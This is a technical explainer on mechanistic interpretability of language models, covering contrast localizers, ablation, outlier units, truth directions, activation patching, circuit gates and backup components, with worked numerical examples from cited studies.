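The numerator is the difference between the average activations. The denominator estimates how much that difference would vary by chance. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on 240 sentences and 1.0 on 240 strings of non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each set. The difference is 0.2 and the denominator is about 0.046, so *t* is about 4.4.

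Welch's test ignores any pairing between the sets, so it can lose the benefit of matched inputs. For example, in a set of 100 matched pairs, a unit's activation might vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.5. Within each pair, it might be higher on the first sentence by about 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Welch's test compares the 0.05 difference with the large variation between sentences and gives a *t* of 0.7. A paired test uses the difference within each pair and gives a *t* of 10. An unpaired localizer would probably miss this unit even though it responds consistently to the contrast.

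### Three studies with different results

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, compared how units in ten models responded to 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They then ablated the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing a random 1 percent of its units. After losing the selected 1 percent, it repeated the word "fool" and produced little else.

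Ablating only 0.125 percent of units clearly reduced performance on three language benchmarks. The effect size, measured as Cohen's *d*, was 0.8 for the selected units and 0.1 for random ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for mathematical reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, but ablation had the expected effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind.

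In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the method to much narrower contrasts. For each of BLiMP's 67 grammatical phenomena, they compared the grammatical sentences with their ungrammatical partners in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used the unpaired test and selected the top 1 percent of units.

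To check that the selection was repeatable, they split each set of 1,000 pairs in half and ran the localizer on each half separately. Depending on the phenomenon, between 63 and 95 percent of the selected units were the same in both halves, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. They then ablated the units selected with one half and tested the model on the other. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for random units.

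That average depends heavily on two models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral lost 12.72, but the other five lost only 3.9 on average, and DeepSeek lost 0.76. The difference between ablating selected units and ablating random ones also shrank when the researchers ablated more of the model. When they ablated 5 percent of units, the selected units caused a loss of 15.17 points, compared with 12.72 for random units. Phenomena with more repeatable units did not show significantly larger losses, so repeatability is not good evidence that a model depends on the units.

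Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the units for different phenomena. The three kinds of agreement they studied (subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun) shared 15 to 23 percent of their units with one another, but only 6 to 8 percent with other phenomena. The researchers take this as evidence that agreement forms a real category within these models.

One of their controls makes this less certain. They replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning of a sentence but left it grammatical. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped by 13 percent with the agreement units, more than the units for most other grammatical phenomena did. Some of the agreement units may therefore respond to unexpected words rather than to agreement.

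*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Its theory-of-mind localizer compared 10 stories in which a character has a false belief with 10 stories in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds involve outdated information, but only the first requires the model to work out what someone thinks. Its mathematics localizer compared 100 sums using numbers from 100 to 200 with 100 sums using numbers from 1 to 20.

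Ablating the top 1 percent of units did not hurt performance significantly more than ablating random units on any of six benchmarks. Ablating the units that the mathematics localizer selected also hurt theory-of-mind performance more than ablating those that the theory-of-mind localizer selected.

Jamaa and colleagues used the units with the lowest *t*-values as a second control. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, ablating these units did more harm than ablating the top units. Their formula makes *t* negative for a unit that responds more to the control inputs, so the lowest-scoring units would be the ones that respond most strongly to easy sums. A model might well need those units for mathematics. That could explain the greater harm, but it can't explain why ablating the top units did no more harm than ablating random ones. Units with *t*-values near zero would be a better control.

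### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Inputs per set | How the researchers tested the ablated model | How they scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | 240 | separate language benchmarks | probability of each possible answer |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues, grammar | 500 | new pairs for the same phenomenon | probability of each sentence |
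| Jamaa and colleagues, theory of mind | 10 | separate benchmarks of stories and dialogues | the letter the model writes |
| Jamaa and colleagues, mathematics | 100 | separate mathematics benchmarks | the letter the model writes |

**Number of inputs.** Ten stories per set are very few for a model with over 100,000 units. If a unit's activations really differ by half a standard deviation between the sets, its expected *t*-value is about 1.1 with 10 inputs per set and 5.5 with 240. With 10 inputs, 1 percent of the units with no real difference will have *t*-values above 2.6 by chance. Many of the top units could therefore have been selected by chance, while units that do respond to beliefs fall below the cutoff. This can't be the whole explanation, since the mathematics localizer used 100 inputs per set and failed too.

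**Breadth of the function.** The language localizer compares sentences with strings of non-words, which differ in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so it can select units involved in almost anything the model does with text. Every language benchmark depends on such units. The mathematics localizer compares large numbers with small ones, but the benchmarks include algebra and geometry, where units that respond to larger numbers may not matter much. The grammar contrasts are narrow too, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested the ablated models on the same kind of sentence they had used to select the units.

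AlKhamissi and colleagues took the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Jamaa and colleagues asked the model to write the letter of the right option, because they also wanted to test whether it understood the prompt. With the letter method, a model could lose points because ablation had disrupted its ability to match answers to letters. If ablating random units also disrupts this ability, the lost points could hide a real difference in reasoning. But AlKhamissi and colleagues got mixed results for theory of mind even with probabilities, so the scoring method can't be the whole explanation either.

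In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) repeated the theory-of-mind experiment with 100 inputs per condition. They had GPT-5 write new stories based on ones from brain-scanning studies. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look first. As a control, the researchers ablated the units whose activations differed least between the two sets of inputs.

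Across 20 models and eight versions of the localizer, ablating the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance slightly more than ablating the controls. The drop was 0.25 on the scale of the paper's statistical model, 0.06 more than for the controls (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.11). Taken separately, the localizers based on false beliefs and on economic games showed the effect, but those based on moral judgements and on ironic or deceitful remarks did not.

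In some models, ablating the selected units also harmed their ability to track objects by about as much, so these units may not be specific to beliefs. The larger number of stories may have helped, but Tsvilodub and colleagues also scored answers by probability, used the last token instead of an average and chose better controls. Their experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

### The outlier objection

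Hanna and colleagues offer a different explanation for the language results. Language models contain a few outlier units whose activations can be 20 times as large as others in the same layer. They argue that methods that compare activations tend to select these units just because their values are large. Just storing these values less precisely can severely degrade a model's output, so setting them to zero could ruin it even if the units had no special role in language.

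Other research supports the claim about sensitivity. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outliers in the older models BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens occur in the training data. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that outliers help predict common words in several modern models, and that ablating very few of them significantly affects performance. The link to token frequency is a particular concern for the contrast between sentences and non-words. Sentences contain more common tokens, so an outlier that responds to frequency could score highly for that reason alone.

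The *t*-test does remove one part of the problem. Take the unit from the earlier example and multiply all its activations by 20:

| | Original unit | Same unit multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on sentences | 1.2 | 24 |
| Mean on non-words | 1.0 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 10 |
| Difference between means | 0.2 | 4 |
| *t*-value | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Average change on sentences when set to zero | 1.2 | 24 |

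The difference between the means is 20 times as large, so ranking units by this difference would strongly favour the second unit. The *t*-value is the same because the standard deviation is also 20 times as large, so a large unit gets no advantage in selection from its size alone.

Size still matters for the ablation. If later layers give both units the same weight, zeroing the large one changes their input 20 times as much. A unit's size also affects layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream according to its overall size. In a stream of 4,096 numbers with a typical size of 1, removing a value of 24 makes every other number about 7 percent larger after normalisation, while removing a value of 1.2 makes them only 0.02 percent larger.

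Comparing the result with that of ablating random units doesn't solve this, because a random 1 percent of units has only a 1 in 100 chance of including any given outlier. If the localizer selects several outliers, ablating its selection will probably do more harm than ablating random units, even if the outliers responded to token frequency rather than to language itself. A fairer control would ablate unselected units with similarly large activations.

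Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a control to test whether the localizer tends to select the same outliers regardless of the contrast. They took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical", so that there was no real contrast to find. Then they ran the localizer on two separate halves of this data. If it had this tendency, the two selections should have overlapped heavily. They overlapped by 1.03 percent, almost exactly what chance would produce.

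No unit in any model was in the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena, which also counts against the objection. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1 percent for 52 of them. Gemma also lost the most accuracy after ablation, so it would be worth checking whether this unit is an outlier.

Shuffling the labels can't rule out outliers that respond to a real difference between the sets, and it doesn't test how much of the harm comes from the size of the ablated units. Zeroing can also disrupt a model because zero is an unusual value for many units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an average activation in place of zero. Accuracy fell by 7.88 points when they ablated the selected units and by 5.82 when they ablated random ones, a much narrower gap than with zeroing.

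However, they describe this average as a single number taken over all units and layers, and in most of the models it was very close to zero. For a unit that normally has a value of 24, substituting this average is hardly different from zeroing. Using each unit's own average would have been a better test.

### Directions instead of single units

A contrast localizer considers units one at a time. But a model may represent a property as a direction in its activations, a pattern across many units in which no single unit changes very much. The simplest way to look for one is to average the activations over each set of inputs and subtract:

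direction = mean activations on set A − mean activations on set B

The result has one number for each unit. To classify a new input, a researcher multiplies each of its activations by the corresponding number and adds up the products. A high total means the input resembles set A.

Marks and Tegmark used this method in 2023 to study how language models represent truth, comparing a set of true statements with a set of false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls it the mass-mean method and contrasts it with logistic regression. Unlike the mass-mean method, which only subtracts averages, logistic regression requires fitting to find the combination of activations that best predicts the labels.

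Outliers are a bigger problem here than in a *t*-test, because the subtraction doesn't adjust for how much each unit normally varies. In the example above, the original unit contributes 0.2 to the direction, and the unit multiplied by 20 contributes 4. A few outliers could dominate the result unless the researcher first rescales the units.

The direction can also reflect any other difference between the sets. If more of the false statements contain "not", for example, it may partly represent negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the truth of factual statements is detectable in early layers but becomes separate from features such as negation only in the middle layers. For arithmetic statements, truth continues to emerge through the late layers. Adding instructions to the prompt also changes the direction. A direction that works on simpler facts can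 do no better than chance when judging a statement requires counting through a list of more than two items.

A direction that classifies statements well may have no effect on what the model does. Researchers can test this by steering, or adding the direction to the activations while the model runs. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared directions specific to one kind of truth with a direction that works across many kinds. Steering with the specific directions made the model more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, while steering with the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may not use the general distinction to produce true answers, even though its activations contain it.

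### An audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined how much results like these depend on how researchers measure them. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

In one experiment, they computed directions for concepts such as Paris by subtracting the average activations on neutral sentences from those on sentences about the concept, then used these directions to steer models. When they multiplied the direction by the same number in every model, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer, but the interventions were not equivalent. The direction was 12 to 27 percent as large as the residual stream it was added to, depending on the model.

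The researchers then expressed the strength of the intervention as a fraction of the size of each model's residual stream. They used one group of concepts to choose the best layer and fraction for each model, and another group to measure the effect. Steering still worked at every model size, but the effect no longer showed a significant trend with model size. The data don't rule out a moderate increase.

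Choosing and testing units on the same inputs caused a similar problem. In one representative model, Wu and colleagues looked for single neurons that responded to a particular concept. The neurons' activations for the concept and for other inputs were about 6 standard deviations apart on the inputs used to select the neurons, but only about 2 apart on new inputs.

In another experiment, they looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English. Ideally, ablating either language's neurons would hurt performance in that language more than in the other, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. Seeing the effect for only one language could have a simpler explanation. For example, if a model's Chinese were easier to disrupt than its English, almost any ablation might hurt Chinese more.

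The Chinese half held in all 17 models, but the English half held in only 5, so only those 5 showed a full double dissociation. The sum of the two effects was positive in every model, which Wu and colleagues count as evidence for some specialisation. This is a weaker test, because a large effect in one half can make up for a failure in the other. In Llama-3.1-70B, ablating the English neurons hurt Chinese more than English, but the effect of ablating the Chinese neurons was large enough to keep the sum positive.

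These results test contrast localizers only indirectly, because Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much a neuron affects the model's prediction error. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the two languages, as a contrast localizer does. With that ranking, the Chinese half and the English half each held in seven of the nine models. The two rankings can disagree because a neuron may be very active on Chinese text without affecting the model's predictions much.

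## Copying activations between paired runs

Comparing activations shows where two runs differ, but many of those differences have no effect on the output. Activation patching copies activations between the runs to find which differences affect the output.

### The procedure

In its usual form, patching works like this:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
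3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as usual from the new value.
4. Record the output, then repeat step 3 for the next activation, until the sweep has covered every layer and position of interest.

The sentence about John, Mary and the milk has 15 tokens, so patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small at each layer and position separately takes 12 × 15 = 180 runs. Patching each attention head at all positions at once takes 144 runs, and patching each head at each position separately takes 2,160. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller parts once it is clear which layers and positions matter.

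Some results of a residual-stream sweep are inevitable. If the two inputs differ only in the third name, restoring the stream at that name before the first layer fully recovers the clean output, because it makes the two runs identical. Restoring the stream at the final "to" after the last layer also fully recovers it, because the model computes its prediction from there. The informative results are in the layers between, where the effect fades at the name and appears at later positions because attention heads move the information.

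To compare patches, researchers usually express each result as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean input, −2 on the corrupted input and 1.5 after the patch. The patch raised the logit difference by 3.5, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 5, so it restored 70 percent of the behaviour. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the result can fall below 0 or above 100 percent. A patched logit difference of 3.5 would give 110 percent, and one of −3 would give −20 percent.

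The ratio is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference. If the two values are 0.1 apart, a patch that moves the logit difference by 0.2 scores 200 percent. Averaging the logit differences over all the pairs before dividing stops a few such pairs from dominating the result.

### Noising and denoising

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising instead copies corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones are necessary for the behaviour. The normalised effect of noising is the drop from the clean result, divided by the difference between the clean and corrupted results.

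Both directions are in current use. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers. It treats the preferred answer as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input, and uses noising by default.

The two directions test different things. Denoising a component tests whether it can produce the behaviour while the rest of the model works from corrupted information, and noising it tests whether the rest of the model can produce the behaviour without it. In the example above, a component that restores 70 percent when denoised might remove only 20 percent when noised, because other components carry the same information.

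Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two imaginary circuits in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. In the first, C works only if both A and B are right. In the second, either one is enough.

| Component patched | C = A AND B, noising | C = A AND B, denoising | C = A OR B, noising | C = A OR B, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | breaks the behaviour | no effect | no effect | restores the behaviour |
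| B | breaks the behaviour | no effect | no effect | restores the behaviour |
| C | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour |

Denoising A in the AND circuit doesn't change the output because B is still corrupted, and noising A in the OR circuit doesn't change it because B is still clean. A researcher who patched in only one direction would find all of one circuit but only C in the other.

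They analyse their "Nobel Peace" example in the same way. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The table shows what patching each part would do, first with two random words as the corrupted input and then with only "Nobel" replaced.

| Part patched | Both words replaced: noising | Both words replaced: denoising | "Nobel" replaced: noising | "Nobel" replaced: denoising |
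|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobel" embedding | breaks | no effect | breaks | restores |
| "Peace" embedding | breaks | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Attention head | breaks | no effect | breaks | restores |
| Neuron | breaks | restores | breaks | restores |

With both words replaced, denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already reflects everything the head and the embeddings did in the clean run, so copying it makes them unnecessary. Denoising can therefore attribute the effects of earlier components to later ones.

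When only "Nobel" is replaced, noising and denoising give matching results. "Peace" is correct in both runs, so the head no longer depends on a second corrupted part. Heimersheim and Nanda give this as another reason to make narrow changes to the input, which make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in a real model

Components in real models often have several inputs that each contribute a share. In 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, called this arrangement an ADDER gate. Changing one input of an ADDER gate moves the output part of the way, whichever direction the patch goes. This gives a way to sort the edges of a circuit:

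- An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

Chen and colleagues checked the sorting into AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by cutting one or two edges that lead into the same component. For AND gates, cutting two edges did little more harm than cutting one. For OR gates, cutting a single edge did almost no harm. For ADDER gates, cutting the second edge added substantially to the harm from the first.

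Most automatic circuit searches use only noising, so they tend to miss edges in OR gates. A small circuit can work with just one edge from each OR gate, and the edge a search keeps may depend on the search order or on random starting values.

The researchers therefore changed three search methods to use both noising and denoising, and tested them on IOI, the greater-than task and an agreement task with words such as "themselves". Removing the new circuits did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, so the new circuits included more of what the model relies on. When run on their own, the new circuits reproduced the behaviour about as well as the noising-only circuits, and better than denoising-only ones.

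Circuits found with both noising and denoising also varied less between runs than circuits found with noising alone. Chen and colleagues compared IOI circuits of 1,000 edges from 30 random seeds. With a method that learns which edges to keep, two noising-only circuits differed in about 90 more edges, on average, than two circuits found with both directions. With a method that tests edges one after another, they differed in 22 more.

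Inputs to the same OR gate nearly always came from components that do the same job, while inputs to the same AND gate usually came from components with different jobs, as expected if the sorting works.

The counts of each type can't show whether AND or OR gates are more common in the model. The method compares noising and denoising circuits of about the same size, because if one were much larger, it would contain many ADDER edges that the other lacks, and the method would mislabel them. But when the two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising.

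Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may contain other gates, such as XOR, whose output is on only when exactly one input is on. Changing either input alone flips the output in both directions, so their method would label an XOR gate as an ADDER.

### What to put in place of an activation

A researcher can also replace an activation with a value that doesn't come from a matched input. The options differ in what they remove and in how unusual the new value is.

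| Replacement | What changes | How unusual it is for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a matched input | only what differs between the two inputs | normal for the component, but may not fit the rest of the run |
| Value from a random input | everything specific to the original input | normal for the component, but results vary with the input chosen |
| Dataset average | everything that varies across the dataset | may be a value that the component never produces |
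| Zero | everything, including any constant part | often far outside the component's usual range |
| Clean value, in a run with Gaussian noise on some embeddings | all information in the noised tokens | the noised embeddings are unlike anything in training |

The last method is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to study factual recall. It is a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a corrupted prompt.

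Heimersheim and Nanda recommend matched inputs in most situations because only matched inputs isolate a single property. Replacing an activation with zero or an average also removes the information the two inputs share, so it can reveal components that a matched pair misses, but it doesn't show which of a component's functions mattered.

Replacing activations with their averages isn't always neutral, because the averages may form a combination that the neurons never produce. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats Nanda's example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle and whose average is at its centre. Mueller considers replacing activations with zero unprincipled, except for units that are normally at zero, such as sparse autoencoder features.

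Zeroing can also break a model in ways that have little to do with the component's job. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The researchers zeroed sets of heads and asked the models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. Some of the damaged models produced loops and stray brackets that no patient would. One search method failed in 19 of 42 settings, and 12 of those failures involved this kind of text. A more cautious method, which added heads to the set one at a time and then dropped any that weren't needed, failed in only four. The researchers didn't try other replacement values, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from using zero.

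### How strong an ablation is

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare replacement values by putting them all on one scale:

corruption fraction = (clean value − replacement value) / (clean value − corrupted value)

An intervention can be scored on a scale where leaving the activation alone gives 0 and replacing it with its value on the matched input, known as patching, gives 1. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives 5/(5 − 3), or 2.5, so zeroing moves the activation two and a half times as far as patching does. On the false statement, the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 5, so zeroing gives 3/(3 − 5), or −1.5. The score is negative because zeroing pushes the neuron further from its value on the true statement, which exaggerates the signal that the statement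 is false instead of removing it.

If the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, the neuron's average might be 4. Replacing its activation with 4 gives a fraction of 0.5 on both statements, which removes the signal without reversing it. This is why mean ablation can have about half the effect of noising. Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit difference on the clean input and −1 on the corrupted input. Noising the component lowers the logit difference by 2, while setting it to its average of zero lowers the difference by only 1.

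Even replacing a neuron's activation with its average can be a strong intervention on a particular pair. If the neuron's activations on the two inputs are 4.9 and 4.7 and its average is 4, replacing 4.9 with 4 changes the activation by 4.5 times the difference between the inputs. The strength of most ablations therefore depends on the data rather than on the researcher's choice.

### Zhang and Nanda's experiments

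*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, tested in 2023 how much such choices affect the results. They made the corrupted run either by adding Gaussian noise to the important tokens, as Meng and colleagues had done, or by swapping those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then copied clean activations into the corrupted run, but didn't test the reverse, called noising. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters.

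The first experiment patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with Gaussian noise, but much more weakly with swapped tokens. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping tokens gave the sharper result.

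Restoring several layers together also produced a higher peak than adding up their separate effects. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the individual effects. Layers may work together, so a strong result for a window doesn't mean that any one layer in it is important.

In the second experiment, Zhang and Nanda looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts. They changed the second "John", patched each attention head in turn, and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads of each type they found when they measured the probability of the right name.

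| Type of head and its job | Heads in the known circuit | Found with a swapped name | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers: copy the recipient's name to the output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative name movers: lower the recipient's logit | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S-inhibition heads: direct the name movers away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate token heads: detect the repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
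| Induction heads: also detect the repetition | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each method found 6 of the 13 heads, but not the same 6. Both missed most of the three name movers, which do the final step of the task. When the researchers changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every variant found all three. Which word they changed mattered more here than whether they used noise or a swapped name.

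Noise also seemed to disrupt the circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 58 percent of their attention to the recipient's name. Swapping the name kept this pattern but reversed the two names' roles. With noise, they gave 26 percent to one name and 21 percent to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104 percent of the logit difference after a swap but only 49 percent after noise. With noise, one of the heads that detect the repeated name appeared to harm performance, although earlier work had found that it helps.

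Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible because they conclude that the noise takes the model outside its normal range, though they call their evidence for this explanation tentative. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the strength of the noise matters greatly. If it is only slightly weaker than the noise Meng and colleagues used, a model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for patching to restore.

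Noise is still an option when no similar token exists. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses it to study a trigger, a sequence of tokens that makes a model switch from English to French. The researchers replace the trigger's embeddings with noise so that the model returns to English, then restore activations one component at a time.

The choice of output measure also affects how strongly the results suggest that the last token of the subject is special. In the factual recall experiment with swapped tokens, that token had 4.33 times as much effect as the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference.

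Using probability as the measure can also hide components that work against the answer. After the name swap, the original recipient's name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The cutoff for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered the probability by 0.022, which was too little to detect the head. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and neither head could be detected this way. Both were still detectable using the logit difference, because it has no lower limit.

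### Backup components

Later components often respond to an ablation in ways that reduce its effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the amount the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond.

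For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, which is surprising because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, and some later MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less.

In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, a component that directly contributes 2 logits would appear to contribute only 0.6, and would rank below a component that contributes 0.8 and has no backup. Because the compensation is incomplete, an important component will often still show some effect.

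Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues rule this out as a general explanation, because they trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout.

In GPT-2 small, the compensation can be almost complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three name movers lowered the IOI logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

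Denoising may not find backup heads either, because it copies a head's activation from the clean run, where the name movers contribute most to the answer and the backups contribute little. An input to an OR gate, by contrast, is fully active on the clean input. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of it in the intact model.

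Their solution is to ablate each candidate twice, first in the intact model and then after removing the main components, and rank the candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. In the IOI circuit, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance, so the result depended on removing the right heads.

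Researchers can use the method only if they already know the main components. The evidence for it is also weaker outside the known IOI backups. In 12 tests, the researchers directly measured how much each head repaired. The ranking agreed with these measurements in 11 of the tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a backup component usually responds to the main component even when nothing has failed, and that an ablation only makes this response visible. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They gradually moved these main neurons from their clean values to their values on the matched statement, and measured how the contributions of later parts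 of the model changed.

The backups' contributions changed in nearly a straight line with the main neurons' contribution. If backups switched on after a failure, their contributions would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these contributed more to the right answer as the main neurons contributed less. The researchers call these 52 counterweights. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

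If a counterweight's response is linear, it responds just as strongly when a researcher restores the main component as when they corrupt it. It therefore shrinks the measured effect in both directions, so using denoising instead of noising wouldn't solve the problem.

The evidence is strongest for single neurons on one kind of question. The researchers also chose the later parts because they raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for models in general. But a constant response fits what Gong and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers.

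Opposition between components is common in ordinary runs too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. When they increased one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition grew, again nearly linearly. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit, which is in GPT-2.

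### Components that work against the answer

The two negative name movers lower the logit of the recipient's name. Noising them therefore improves the model's performance, and denoising them in a corrupted run worsens it, so their normalised effects are negative in both directions. A researcher who looks only for large positive effects will leave them out of the circuit.

Leaving out the harmful components can make a poor circuit look complete. Suppose the helpful components add 4 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 2. A circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones also gives 2, so it appears to recover 100 percent of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. A partial solution is to measure KL divergence, the overall difference between two sets of output probabilities. It penalises a change in either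 direction, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

A harmful component may be doing something useful on other text, limiting the model's confidence, or offsetting what other components contribute. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from the small model Pythia-410M. The backup heads contributed more, while other heads that had been suppressing the copied answer gradually stopped doing so. Much of the apparent harm therefore depended on the retrieval heads' contribution.

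### Two sufficient causes

An effect can also disappear because it has two causes at once, each sufficient on its own. In a standard example from philosophy that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither rock counts as a cause if a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened.

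Philosophers call this overdetermination. It could happen in a network when a component's output levels off. Suppose the output can't exceed 10 and two earlier neurons each supply 10. Ablating either neuron alone doesn't change the output, and only ablating both reveals that they matter.

Backup heads are an example of what philosophers call preemption. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. A researcher can distinguish preemption from overdetermination by removing one component and measuring the other's contribution, which grows in preemption but stays the same in overdetermination because it was already enough.

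Mueller recommends both removing a component's activation when it is present and inserting it when it is absent. Inserting it detects overdetermination, where either of two neurons can produce the effect alone. Detecting preemption, where a backup component acts only if the main one doesn't, requires removing the main component first. Testing every combination of components would detect both, but 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test.

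In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of redundant components usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small are closer to true overdetermination, since cutting one edge did very little. But GPT-2 small is not a large model, and gates are a simplified description of what its components do.

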